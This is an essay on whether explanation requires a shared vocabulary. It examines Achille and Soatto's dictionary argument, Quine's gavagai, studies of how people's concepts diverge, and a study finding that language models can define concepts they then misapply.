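# Does explanation require a shared vocabulary between explainer and explainee?

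## What explaining involves and what two parties might share

In the everyday sense, to explain something is to help somebody understand it. Teachers explain the causes of a war, doctors explain a diagnosis, and programmers have tried for several decades to make software explain its own output. Explanations usually come in words that both sides already know, and both philosophers of science and computer scientists have addressed whether this is necessary. In *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, Achille and Soatto (2022) treat explaining as communicating a concept, and hold that it requires a finite set of symbols shared by both parties.

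The first programs that explained their own conclusions printed a trace of their reasoning. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) point out in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* that such a trace assumes a user who understands its technical information, which in practice meant the system's designer. The designer and the program shared a vocabulary because the designer had written it. Designers don't write such a vocabulary for neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights. A network comes to rely on whatever patterns help it sort its examples, including patterns that people may never have named.

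The explainer gives an explanation, the explainee receives it, and the explanandum is the thing being explained. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) illustrates these terms with a smart-home app that explains the workings of a coffee machine to the residents. The app and the coffee machine are separate systems, so an explainer can explain something other than itself. Leue and colleagues also count describing a system to other systems as explainability, so the explainee need not be a person.

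In an invented example, a neural network accurately sorts photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous. It relies partly on features with ordinary names, such as white gills or a ring around the stem, and partly on a surface texture of the cap that people have no word for. "Rough" and "scaly" each apply to some caps that have the texture and many that lack it. A forager photographs a mushroom, the network outputs "poisonous", and the forager wants to know why.

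### Facts, acts and understanding

We have to settle what counts as an explanation before asking whether the forager and the explainer need a common vocabulary, because people use the word for different things. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, sorts the uses by what can be the subject of the verb "explain". In his example, a lecturer called Jon explains the action potential, the brief electrical pulse in a nerve cell, to his class. The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane also explains it, as do the equations of the Hodgkin-Huxley model and, at a stretch, the mental representation in Jon's head. Craver's test is to join two of these subjects in one sentence. "Jon and the ions explain the action potential" sounds wrong because Jon explains it by teaching, while the ions explain it by producing the pulse.

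Three of these matter for the question of vocabulary: the facts that account for an event, the act of telling somebody about them, and the understanding that results. Equations and lecture notes belong with the act, since they are what the explainer hands over. *What can polysemy tell us about theories of explanation?* discusses the dispute among philosophers over whether the verb "explain" is strictly ambiguous. The distinction here doesn't depend on the outcome, because the facts, the act and the understanding are different things whatever one calls them.

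According to the ontic view, the facts themselves are the real explanation. Its best-known defender, Wesley Salmon, wrote in a passage Craver quotes that explanations of nonhuman facts "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them". On this view, the question of a shared vocabulary hardly arises, because an explanation does not need an explainee. Certain pixels and weights had already led the network to output "poisonous" before the forager asked for an explanation.

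The mushroom's texture helps explain the network's output, but the mushroom is poisonous because of some toxin, not because of its texture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* makes the same point with a falling barometer, which is a good sign of a storm but doesn't explain it. A forager who asks "why is it poisonous?" may want an explanation of either the network's output or the mushroom's toxicity.

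Angela Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation*, objects that the ontic sense of explanation cannot so easily exclude the audience. Vampire bats that have fed regurgitate blood for bats that have not. The answer to why bats share food concerns the evolution of cooperation, while the answer to why they regurgitate blood concerns anatomy. An ontic theorist can accept this by insisting that the question be specified first. But Potochnik holds that even the same question, such as why the bats share selectively rather than not at all, has different explanations for a biologist interested in natural selection and for one interested in how the trait passes from one generation to the next, and that neither biologist's answer is an explanation for the other.

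If Potochnik is right, which facts explain something depends on what the audience wants to know. This dependence on the audience's interests doesn't establish that the two parties need common words. Her bat example does illustrate a modest requirement, that the two parties to any explanation must somehow have the same explanandum in mind.

The question of vocabulary becomes important when we consider the act of explaining. Craver imagines Jon giving an impeccably accurate lecture on the action potential that leaves the students completely confused, perhaps because they lack the background it presupposes or cannot handle its language. Has Jon explained the action potential? According to Peter Achinstein's 1983 theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a person explains something only if he utters words with the intention of making it understandable, by producing the knowledge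 that his words give a correct answer to a question. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, describe this as making explanation an illocutionary act, which is defined by the speaker's intention, rather than a perlocutionary act, which is defined by its effect on the hearer. If intention is what counts, a lecturer who speaks in a language none of the students knows may still be explaining, though unsuccessfully.

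Gaszczyk's *Helping others to understand* sets a stricter standard, on which an explanation is proper only if it puts the audience in a position to understand. But a speaker who breaks this norm can still be explaining, just as a false assertion is still an assertion. So neither theory requires a shared vocabulary for someone to be explaining. The claim worth testing is that explaining can succeed only if the parties share symbols.

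An old counterexample to that claim comes from the philosopher Michael Scriven, who remarked that one can explain to a mechanic in a Yugoslav garage what has gone wrong with the car without using any language. Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, thought this irrelevant because he was analysing scientific explanation. He compared the objection to faulting a definition of mathematical proof because it does not fit "86 proof Scotch".

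Hempel's reply is a fair defence of his own theory, but it doesn't show that explanation needs a *shared* vocabulary. For him, an explanation is an argument whose premises include at least one law and whose conclusion describes the event being explained. Arguments consist of sentences, so explanation requires language by definition, but it doesn't require an audience. A sound argument in a notation that only its author could read would still qualify. The garage example still stands as a case of telling somebody something, and an advocate of shared symbols has to say what the driver and the mechanic had in common.

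Understanding is a state of the explainee, and people often reach it with no explainer present. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a father hears a high-pitched wail from the next room and runs to his daughter. He has explained the sound to himself as her cry, perhaps without putting it into words. To do this he needs concepts, in whatever form his brain stores them (their encoding), and background knowledge. Sokol and Flach (2021) stress in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that any understanding depends on such knowledge. He does not need to share the concepts or the knowledge with anyone.

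Gaszczyk describes a teacher who reads a textbook aloud without understanding any of it. The students may still understand it perfectly well. In this case, the vocabulary that matters is the one they share with the textbook's author.

### What the driver and the mechanic had in common

The least that two parties can share is a common world, or at least a common medium such as sound or a screen. Two people with a car in front of them, for example, can both see it, touch it and hear the noise it makes. Some writers think this can be enough for explanation. Rosenfeld and Richardson, applying Achinstein's theory to AI, describe a network that compares two pictures and gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. Most people cannot follow how it arrives at the score. On this view, showing them the two pictures so that they can check the similarity for themselves can serve as an explanation.

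The pictures let a user judge whether the score is reasonable, but even if that counts as an explanation, they don't show how the network computed the score. Rosenfeld and Richardson themselves distinguish a justification, which gives the user grounds to accept a decision, from an account of the logic that produced it. By that standard, the pictures are a justification. Similarly, the forager could look at the photograph for an hour and learn nothing about why the network output "poisonous".

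A symbol is a finite token that stands for something, such as a word, a road sign, or a marked spot on a photograph. Achille and Soatto use "dictionary" for a set of symbols that several agents share, which is commonly called a "shared vocabulary" when the symbols are words. Sharing a symbol can require very little agreement. Achille and Soatto give the example of a pixel's location, where two parties can agree on "row 40, column 112" without agreeing on anything about what the photograph shows there. The driver's pointing finger was arguably a symbol of this sort. If so, Scriven's garage example shows explanation without words but not without symbols, and how damaging it is depends on how broadly one defines "symbol".

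The concept is what the symbol stands for. In Achille and Soatto's theory, it is whatever lies behind a possibly infinite set of observations. Their definitions use "concept" and "symbol" interchangeably because communication is beyond the scope of the paper, but working out what two parties share requires distinguishing them. A forager and an explainer may both use the word "rough" but draw its boundary in different places, so that they share the symbol but only part of the concept, or none of it. People can also share a concept without a symbol. Two foragers who have each handled thousands of mushrooms might both recognise the nameless texture on sight but have no way to mention it over the telephone.

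Parties also need to combine symbols in the same way. A forager who knows what "white gills" and "ring" mean, but confuses "white gills and a ring" with "white gills or a ring", would collect the wrong set of mushrooms. Achille and Soatto treat combining a dictionary's elements as reasoning, which they distinguish from having the dictionary.

Common ground is what both parties to a conversation know and assume the other knows. It is not quite the same as any of the four (the world, the symbols, the concepts, the rules for combining). Jon's students may know every word of his lecture and still be lost, because he assumes they know a fact about cell membranes that nobody has taught them. And two people may both know the word "gills" but avoid it because each thinks the other doesn't.

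### Versions of the claim

"Explanation requires a shared vocabulary" is therefore several claims. As a claim of necessity, it means that no act of explaining succeeds without shared symbols, so a single success without them would refute it. Another claim is that shared symbols are sufficient, which is plainly false if taken literally. Craver gives two examples. In one, Jon tells his class, in words every student understands, that black holes in the endoplasmic reticulum (a structure inside the cell) produce action potentials. In the other, he gives a fine lecture to students who are thinking about their evening plans. The version worth discussing is that shared symbols are sufficient when the message is true and the explainee is attentive. The word "rough" suggests that something else is needed even then.

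The shared symbols might have to exist before the explanation begins, or they might develop during it. Suppose the explainer shows the forager twenty caps that have the texture and twenty that lack it, and writes the letter T under the first twenty. If the lesson works, the two now share a symbol that neither had at the start. This would refute the claim that the whole vocabulary must exist beforehand. It would not refute the weaker claim that a successful explanation involves a shared symbol at some point, but that claim may be trivial, since almost any success could produce a new label. To be interesting, it has to mean that the symbol helped the explanation succeed.

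In the lesson with the forty caps, the forager already had to understand that a letter under a picture marks a kind, and that the pictures without letters were there for contrast. So we must also ask whether the parties need to start with every symbol the explanation uses or only a small stock from which they can build the rest. The strongest version of the claim requires all of the symbols in advance, while the weakest requires only some of them by the end. Evidence against the strongest version may not count against the weakest, and it would be a mistake to defend the strongest with arguments that support only the weakest.

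### What three accounts would require

The forager wants to know why the network output "poisonous". On a dictionary-based account like Achille and Soatto's, the explainer has to match the network's encoding to symbols that the forager has. The forager has one for white gills but not for the texture, so the explainer can mark where the texture appears on the photograph or try to establish a new symbol for it, as with the letter T. Saying "because the cap is rough" would mislead, because the forager calls other things rough too.

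A causal account starts from the network instead of the forager. As the philosopher Bernhard Nickel states this kind of account, information about an event is explanatory only if it is causal information about that event. The explainer therefore has to find out what made a difference to the output. The standard way is an intervention, which means forcing a variable to take a chosen value and seeing what else changes. Here the explainer could edit the photograph to make the cap's surface smooth, leave everything else unchanged, and run the network again. If the output changes from "poisonous" to "edible", the texture mattered. Computer scientists often write such dependencies as a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify which variables depend on which.

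On an uncertainty-based account, a good explanation would leave the forager better able to predict the network's next output. Hempel had already described an explanation as an argument that the event "was to be expected", and later versions measure how far a message changes the explainee's beliefs, or how many bits it reveals about the output (the mutual information between message and output). An explanation can meet this standard without meeting the causal requirement. Suppose that mushrooms with the texture happen to grow only under birches, and that the network ignores the trees. "It was growing under a birch" would then help a forager who can recognise birches to predict the output, even though painting the birch out of the photograph would not change that output.

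## The argument that explanation requires a shared dictionary

Achille and Soatto discuss explanation only briefly, late in a paper on whether a computer can tie a physical object or a person to a single digital identity, such as an account, now that software can fake faces and voices. Their remarks take up a footnote, a short subsection on communication and one paragraph near the end. They borrow their terms from a theory of concepts that Achille and Soatto built to address the identity question.

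### How a machine comes to understand a concept

Achille and Soatto define a concept's efflux as all the data through which it could ever be observed. The efflux of "even number" is 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the efflux of a particular person is every photograph and recording that sensors could ever make of her. An efflux is usually infinite, and a dataset is the finite part of it that somebody has collected. Two concepts with the same efflux are indistinguishable in this theory.

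A brain or a computer can't store an infinite efflux, so it has to store something finite in its place. This is the encoding, which Achille and Soatto define as a computer program. The program can be a discriminator, which takes any item and always halts, and outputs 1 if the item belongs to the efflux and 0 if it doesn't. It can also be a generator, which lists the items of the efflux so that each one eventually appears. Generators can encode more concepts than discriminators. For example, a generator for "programs that eventually halt" can run more and more programs for more and more steps and print each one that stops, but Turing's halting theorem rules out a discriminator for the same concept.

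After each observation, a learner outputs an encoding as its current guess. It understands a concept if, after finitely many observations, it settles on a correct encoding and never changes it again. In symbols, there is some number T such that F(oᵗ) = p for every t ≥ T, where F is the learner, oᵗ is the first t observations, and p is a correct encoding. The definition doesn't require the learner, or anybody else, to know when T has been reached.

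In 1967 E. Mark Gold described a learner that understands every concept in a very large class. It works through a list of all the encodings and always guesses the first one that fits everything it has seen so far. Suppose the list runs "multiple of 1", "multiple of 2", "multiple of 3" and so on, and the concept to be learned is "multiple of 6". A teacher labels some numbers:

- 12, yes. The learner guesses "multiple of 1", which fits.
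- 9, no. This rules out "multiple of 1", so the learner moves to "multiple of 2".
- 4, no. This rules out 2 and 4, while the earlier labels rule out 3 and 5. The learner moves to "multiple of 6" and stays there for good.

Gold proved that this always works if every concept in the class has an encoding, a program can list the encodings, and no two concepts have the same efflux. Only finitely many wrong encodings can come before the first correct one in the list, and an observation eventually rules out each of them. No other rule is uniformly faster, because any rule that is faster than Gold's on one concept is slower on another. Achille and Soatto call the learner "utterly useless in practice" because it soon needs more time and memory than any computer can provide, but they use it to show that understanding from finite data is possible at all.

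The learner needs the "no" labels here. If the teacher had shown only multiples of 6, the learner would have guessed "multiple of 1" forever, because every whole number is a multiple of 1. More generally, Gold proved that if a class contains every finite concept and at least one infinite one, then for any learner there is a sequence of purely positive examples that misleads it.

### Four premises

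Achille and Soatto define communication as using a shared dictionary, which is always finite, to link different encodings of the same concept in different brains or devices. They treat explaining as communicating a concept, so by their definition explaining requires a shared dictionary.

1. Different agents encode the same concept differently, and they cannot usefully inspect each other's encodings.
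2. To communicate a concept is to link one agent's encoding of it to another's.
3. Only a symbol from a shared dictionary can make that link.
4. To explain is to communicate a concept.
5. Therefore, explaining requires a shared dictionary.

The conclusion follows from premises 2, 3 and 4 alone. The point about encodings is meant to support the claim that only a symbol can make the link. Gold's theorem supports none of the four premises, because it concerns a single learner and its data, with no second agent.

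**Encodings differ and are inaccessible.** It is safe to say that encodings differ. One program for "even number" might divide by two and look at the remainder, another might check the last digit, and there are infinitely many others. It is less certain that encodings are inaccessible. This is reasonable to assume about people. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) notes that we cannot run an experiment inside someone's brain to find out what a sentence means to them. But anyone who has a neural network's file can read all its weights.

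Achille and Soatto anticipate this and add that encodings are "not meaningful to share" even when they are accessible. This is false of two copies of the same network, since one can take over the other's weights. It is also doubtful for some networks that differ. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for finding features that several separately trained image models share, such as clouds, children and distinctive textures. The method also finds features that depend strongly on one model, so the encodings overlap only partly. Finding the overlap takes a third party with access to all the models, and nobody has such access to both a network and a forager. The premise therefore holds when at least one of the parties is a person, and fails for some pairs of machines.

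If communication links two encodings of one concept, the explainee must already have the concept. A doctor who says "appendicitis" to a colleague communicates a concept. A student learning what appendicitis is has no encoding to link to, so the doctor teaching them is not communicating the concept, and in Achille and Soatto's terms the student is learning from data. This makes "explanation" much narrower than the everyday word, which mainly covers teaching.

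A second gap is that a concept on its own doesn't answer a why-question. If the explainer says "white gills" and the forager thinks of white gills, their encodings have been linked, but she still hasn't learned that the gills led the network to output "poisonous". Linking encodings is at most part of giving her an explanation.

**Only a shared symbol can make the link.** Achille and Soatto define communication in two ways. Their subsection on the topic includes "through a shared dictionary" in the definition, which makes the premise true by definition. Their footnote says that communicating a concept means only putting "different entities into correspondence". Under that definition, the premise is a claim that could be false, and it conflicts with another part of the paper, which says that agents build a dictionary by connecting their encodings through shared observations. If they do, observations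 can connect two encodings before any symbol exists.

A later paper turns this into a theorem. Parameshwara, Achille and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Visual Foundation Models of Physical Scenes*, define a scene as any hidden variable S that accounts for all the correlations among an agent's measurements. Once S is fixed, no measurement carries information about any other:

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ p(y₁|S) ⋯ p(yₙ|S) dP(S)

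Many different variables can do this for the same measurements, so each agent may arrive at its own. The paper's term for this is "perceptual Babel." But if each agent strips its scene down to the minimum that still accounts for the measurements, there are functions that translate each agent's minimal scene into the other's. This is because the pair of scenes taken together is also a scene, both stripped versions are minimal for that pair, and minimal versions of a single scene always translate into one another.

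The theorem uses no symbols, so it refutes the idea that only a symbol can relate two encodings. But it assumes that both agents have access to the same measurements and have stripped their scenes down perfectly, which no real brain or network does. It also guarantees only that a translation exists, not that either agent could find it without looking inside the other. So it doesn't refute the weaker idea that agents who can't look inside each other need something public to use the translation.

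Whether that public thing has to be a symbol depends, as with the driver's pointing finger, on how broadly one uses the word. If one forager holds up a cap with the nameless texture, another who knows the texture may well think of the right concept, although the cap is not a token from a finite set that they agreed on. The gesture is ambiguous, since she might mean the colour, but a second cap with the same texture and a different colour would help. The cap is a counterexample to the premise unless Achille and Soatto count it as a symbol, in which case anything one person can show another is a symbol and the premise has little content.

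*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) proposes that a person and a machine can communicate by symbols when the names the person gives to her own concepts can be transferred to the machine's representations without a change of meaning. On this account, shared names help only if the person's concepts already correspond to the machine's.

**To explain is to communicate a concept.** Achille and Soatto stipulate this definition, writing that they have "restricted the use of the term". They mention causality and uncertainty as other things that people ask of explanations. A stipulated definition can't be false, but it also can't establish anything about explanation in the ordinary sense. Other researchers use the word differently. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book about robots that make plans, treats a common vocabulary as an assumption that can fail, and devotes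 a chapter to explaining without one. The chapter's remedy, though, is to ask the user for concepts and train classifiers to detect them, which amounts to supplying the missing vocabulary.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows largely from its definitions of "communication" and "explanation". Its substantive claim is that minds without direct access to each other can communicate only through something public. That is more plausible than the claim that they need a finite list of agreed tokens.

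### Does a finite dictionary leave most concepts unexplainable?

Achille and Soatto also argue that because the dictionary is finite, agents can use it to communicate no more primary concepts than it has symbols, so "most concepts cannot be communicated or explained". If the dictionary has 10,000 symbols and the class of concepts is infinite, all but 10,000 of the concepts have no symbol.

The obvious objection is that people combine symbols. A thousand words yield a million strings of two words and 10¹⁵ strings of five, and strings can be any length. With the ten digits and the phrase "multiple of", a speaker can name any of the infinitely many concepts in the example above.

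Achille and Soatto's definitions strengthen the objection. Every concept in their theory has an encoding, which is a program and therefore a finite string of characters. Two programmers who share the hundred or so characters of a programming language can therefore describe any concept the theory covers. A counting argument would work for concepts in general, because there are uncountably many sets of whole numbers and only countably many finite strings. But a set that no program can recognise or list has no encoding, so their theory excludes it.

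They can reply that they restrict the claim to primary concepts, which a learner draws directly from data, and leave the combining of symbols outside the paper's scope. They also note that communicating with humans would require a shared language, not just a shared dictionary. With these restrictions the counting claim is true, but it means little more than that fifty road signs, each read alone, can convey fifty messages.

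The restriction also can't support the conclusion that most concepts can't be explained, because whether a concept is primary depends on how a person learned it. One person might learn "multiple of 6" from labelled numbers, while another is told that it means "divisible by both 2 and 3". The efflux is the same in both cases, so by the theory's own standard they have the same concept. The person who learned it from data can explain it to others by combining symbols.

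Gold's learner raises a further difficulty, because the teacher in that example could convey any concept in the class with just two symbols, "yes" and "no", given enough labelled numbers. The lesson with the forty mushroom caps worked the same way. Achille and Soatto can answer that this is learning and not communication, but then the claim that most concepts "cannot be explained" no longer implies that one agent can't pass them on to another.

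There is a better reason to expect that some concepts will resist explanation, which is that their descriptions are too long. Two years later Achille and Soatto took part in a project that measures descriptions by length. Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding*, wanted to measure how similar two pictures are, a question that arises in copyright disputes. They let a model describe each picture in ordinary sentences of increasing length, and they refer to these captions as "explanations". For each budget of C bits, the best description h of a picture x is the one that makes x most probable:

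h*(C) = the h that minimises −log p(x|h), subject to −log p(h) ≤ C

In one example, the pictures show a small red Fiat and a red Ferrari. A short description such as "a red car" fits both equally well. When longer descriptions are allowed, the best ones are "Red Fiat 500 car" for the first and "A Ferrari" for the second. Two pictures are more similar if it takes more words to tell them apart.

The possible descriptions here are all English sentences, not a fixed list of symbols. C bits can distinguish at most 2ᶜ of them, or about a million for 20 bits. Stated in terms of length, the counting claim is both true and interesting. Any fixed limit on length allows only finitely many descriptions, so most concepts in an infinite class take longer to describe than a given explainee can manage. The limit comes more from the explainee's time and memory than from the number of words in the dictionary.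 The mushroom texture may be an example, since the network's weights describe it exactly but are no use to a forager.

Achille and colleagues also prove that no way of describing things is canonical. If the system that reconstructs pictures from descriptions is powerful enough to fit any picture perfectly, the measured distance between any two pictures falls to zero, and the measure becomes useless. Somebody has to choose a restricted kind of description to get a meaningful distance, and they choose natural language. This fits the remark in the 2022 paper that explanations are not unique because they depend on the dictionary the parties share.

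### Testing a machine on the digits of π

When no symbol is available, Achille and Soatto propose that the explainer use continuous validation, which means testing the other agent endlessly. They illustrate this with π, whose efflux is the set of all its opening strings of digits (3, 3.1, 3.14 and so on).

Suppose a teacher shows a machine the digits 3.141592 and asks it to continue. If the machine computes 355/113 instead of π, it will match all six decimals but give 9 as the seventh, where π has 6. A test of ten decimals would catch this error, but not a program that prints the first billion decimals correctly and then prints only zeros. For a test of any length, there is a program that passes it and fails on the next digit.

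Gold's learner would eventually get π right, as long as π belongs to the class on its list. If 355/113 came before π on the list, the learner would guess the fraction until the seventh decimal arrived and then move on. After finitely many such changes, it would stop at a correct program. But nobody can tell from its guesses so far whether it will change again. A learner can therefore have understood a concept for years without anyone being able to certify it. Unlike the claim about dictionaries, this conclusion follows from the mathematics.

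However, endless testing is necessary only if the examiner can see nothing but the machine's output. Someone who could read the program might recognise a known formula for π and prove that every digit will be correct. No general method can do this for every program, but mathematicians do it for particular ones. The argument for endless testing therefore depends on the premise that encodings are inaccessible, and is weaker where that premise is doubtful.

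The argument also depends on a demand for certainty that teachers don't make. They set an exam, look at the answers and move on. Achille and Soatto allow for this when they say that a concept can count as understood until a test shows otherwise. For most purposes a varied finite test is good evidence, but not when somebody has a motive to pass the test without understanding the concept. Achille and Soatto are interested in that situation, since their examples include software that impersonates a person.

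They first present validation as the alternative for concepts that have no symbol, but in their closing discussion they also require it for concepts that have one. The recipient has to connect the symbol to the right encoding, and only testing against the efflux can show whether that has happened. If the explainer and the forager share the symbol "white gills", she doesn't have to learn the concept from nothing, but the explainer still has to watch her sort some mushrooms.

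### Shared experience, pixels and faces in toast

Achille and Soatto make three concessions that narrow their claim, one of which concerns where dictionaries come from. In their closing discussion, they say that a learner cannot make its understanding known unless a shared dictionary is available "beforehand". But they also describe how a dictionary could emerge among agents in a shared medium who each form their own representation of things they experience at the same time. The two passages are compatible if "beforehand" means before the symbol is used in an explanation, rather than before the agents have had any contact. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) proposes a learning procedure of this sort for machines, in which the machine gets explanations paired with observations and gradually learns to interpret the language, much as a baby learns what "this soap stings" predicts. Achille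 and Soatto add that even after a dictionary has emerged, the agents can't be certain that their encodings represent the same concept, because they have only finitely many shared observations.

They also admit symbols that are not words, including pixel locations and subsets of the image. They think such symbols are why some researchers discuss methods for locating things in pictures under the name of "explainability". This concedes more than it seems to, because an image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 locations but 2^65,536 subsets, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. A dictionary that includes them all is still finite, but its size hardly limits what people can point at. However, pointing only conveys where something is. An outline drawn around part of the mushroom's cap encloses its colour and shape as well as the texture, and the forager cannot tell which of them the network used.

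The third concession is that linking a symbol to something does not guarantee an explanation. Their example is pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in things like toast, which they mention in a single sentence without spelling out what goes wrong. Two people who look at the toast and both say "face" share the word and probably the concept too. But no face produced the pattern, so "because there is a face in it" would be a false explanation of why the toast looks as it does. Somebody could mislead an image classifier's users in the same way by attaching a familiar word to a pattern of the classifier's activity that only happens to resemble the familiar thing.

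Sharing a symbol can also fail because one party cannot represent the concept. Achille and Soatto prove that a feed-forward neural network, which passes its input through a fixed series of steps without looping back, cannot encode "even number". The numbers for which such a network outputs "yes" form a finite collection of intervals on the number line, so it gives the same answer for every number beyond the last endpoint. The proof assumes that the network receives each number as a single quantity; a network built to look only at the last digit could encode the concept. A person and the network in the proof could share the word "even" and classify every number up to a billion the same way, but the network would still lack the concept.

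### Later papers put sentences in place of symbols

In 2022 Achille and Soatto pictured a dictionary in which each symbol stands for one concept. Their later work on language models relies less on single symbols. Soatto and colleagues define a meaning as a class of complete sentences that count as equivalent, and leave meaning undefined for single tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. Two sentences can belong to the same class without sharing a token. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (2023), which Achille and Soatto wrote with others, represents a sentence's meaning by the range of texts a language model might continue it with.

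When sentences are the unit, the number of meanings no longer depends on the number of words, so the original counting claim loses its basis. The two parties must still group sentences in the same way. Soatto and colleagues hold that the text alone cannot determine this grouping. In current language models, human judgement determines it, but that judgement can vary, and two annotators may give the same sentence contrary meanings. Physical objects allow another kind of check, since someone who doubts that a picture shows a chair can try to sit on the object itself.

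Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, consider a program that searches for solutions to problems and can check each candidate. It could in principle solve any solvable problem by trying every possibility, so the benefit of experience is speed. Coining names is one way to get faster. If a series of steps keeps turning up in proofs, naming it, for example as "the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality", shortens every later proof that uses it, and the search finds shorter proofs sooner. The set of symbols grows as the solver learns, whereas the 2022 paper treated it as fixed.

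The same mathematics also applies to hints from outside. If a hint p shortens the solver's own description of the solution h by I(h:p) bits, the search becomes 2^I(h:p) times faster, so ten useful bits make it about a thousand times faster. The saving depends on the solver as well as the hint, because a hint in a notation that the solver cannot interpret saves no time, and one that it can partly interpret saves some. A shared vocabulary would then be a matter of degree, and without one a solution would be slower to find but not impossible. However, the result applies only where the solver can check its own answers, and a forager who wants to know why the network output "poisonous" usually cannot.

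## Whether sharing a word means sharing a concept

Explainers rely on a word to call up the right concept in the explainee. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no amount of evidence can show that it does.

Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". One sighting also fits "animal" or "white", but the linguist can rule these out by pointing at other things, asking "gavagai?" and seeing whether the speaker assents. No number of such tests can rule out some other meanings, such as "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so a speaker who meant this would assent on exactly the same occasions. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first he has to translate the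 speaker's word for "same". If he translates it as "part of the same animal as", the rabbit-part reading still fits.

In Achille and Soatto's theory, this puzzle more or less disappears. Any photograph of a rabbit is also a photograph of undetached rabbit parts, so the two concepts arguably have the same efflux and count as indistinguishable. Confusing them would also do little harm in an explanation. If the speaker says that the dog is barking because of a gavagai, a linguist who looks for a rabbit will find the cause. Readings like "white animal" do cause trouble, because they can fit every example so far and fail on the next.

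Learners have to choose among such readings with few examples, and current AI models are often bad at it. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tests 16 models on learning a visual concept from one positive example and a few negative ones. Ten scored between 0.46 and 0.69 even when they received the pictures' contents as text and so could not misread an image. Fifteen of the 16 scored at least 0.98 when they only had to apply a rule they were given. Most of the models therefore did much better when told the rule than when shown examples of it.

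### How many concepts lie behind "finch"

Quine's linguist at least knows that he may have misunderstood. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for conceptual differences among people who speak the same language. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave each a single word naming one of ten animals or one of ten politicians. Each participant answered 36 questions, such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?", and then answered them all again. With every answer, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree.

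People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so some of the differences between people were noise. To allow for this, Marti and colleagues used a statistical model that sorts participants into clusters, on the assumption that two members of a cluster differ only about as much as one person's answers do when she is asked twice. The model is biased toward few clusters and adds another only if the answers justify it. With up to 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 clusters for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians.

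A sample of this size misses rare concepts, much as a week of trapping misses rare beetles. Ecologists have a formula for estimating how many species they have missed, and Marti and colleagues applied a refinement of it to concepts. The basic version is:

total ≈ S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

Here S is the number of clusters found among n people, f₁ is the number of clusters with one member, and f₂ is the number with two. Suppose 100 people fall into ten clusters, of which four have one member and two have two. The estimate is 10 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 14. For the real data, the estimates ranged from about 5 to 50 concepts per word, which Marti and colleagues summarise as at least ten to thirty for common nouns.

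The dozen clusters matter because no single one contained nearly everybody. The chance that two randomly chosen people shared a cluster was between 14% and 70% for the animals, depending on the word, and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

The participants were largely unaware of this. They expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Even people who gave rare answers tended to think they were in the majority. Participants' estimates rose only on questions where more than about 80% of people agreed with them.

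In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided over whether seals are graceful. The number of clusters was similar, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have disagreed about the meaning of the adjective rather than about the animal.

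Marti and colleagues use the word "concept" more broadly than Achille and Soatto do. Two birdwatchers who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin might still point to exactly the same birds at a feeder, and they would then have the same concept in the efflux sense. Marti and colleagues didn't ask anyone to pick out finches or explain anything, so their study doesn't measure how often such differences spoil an explanation. Their finding about overconfidence bears more directly on explanation, because an explainer who assumes that the explainee means the same thing by a word has no reason to check.

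### Language models that define a word and misapply it

The short exams teachers use to check understanding work better than Achille and Soatto's argument for continuous validation might suggest. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) propose that these exams work because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An exam therefore needs only enough questions to catch the mistakes people actually make.

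Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels each relevant string of text, such as a poem or a definition, as valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly in full only if they have the correct interpretation. Nothing guarantees that a machine's interpretation is one that humans ever have, so a machine could answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

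To test for this, they asked seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Of the definitions, 94.2% were correct. The models then had to use the concepts by classifying examples, producing new ones, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when it had to use the scheme, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

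When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still got about 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. The error rate on generation ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL. On classification, the models got about 28% of the examples wrong overall. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that 1 would correspond to guessing.

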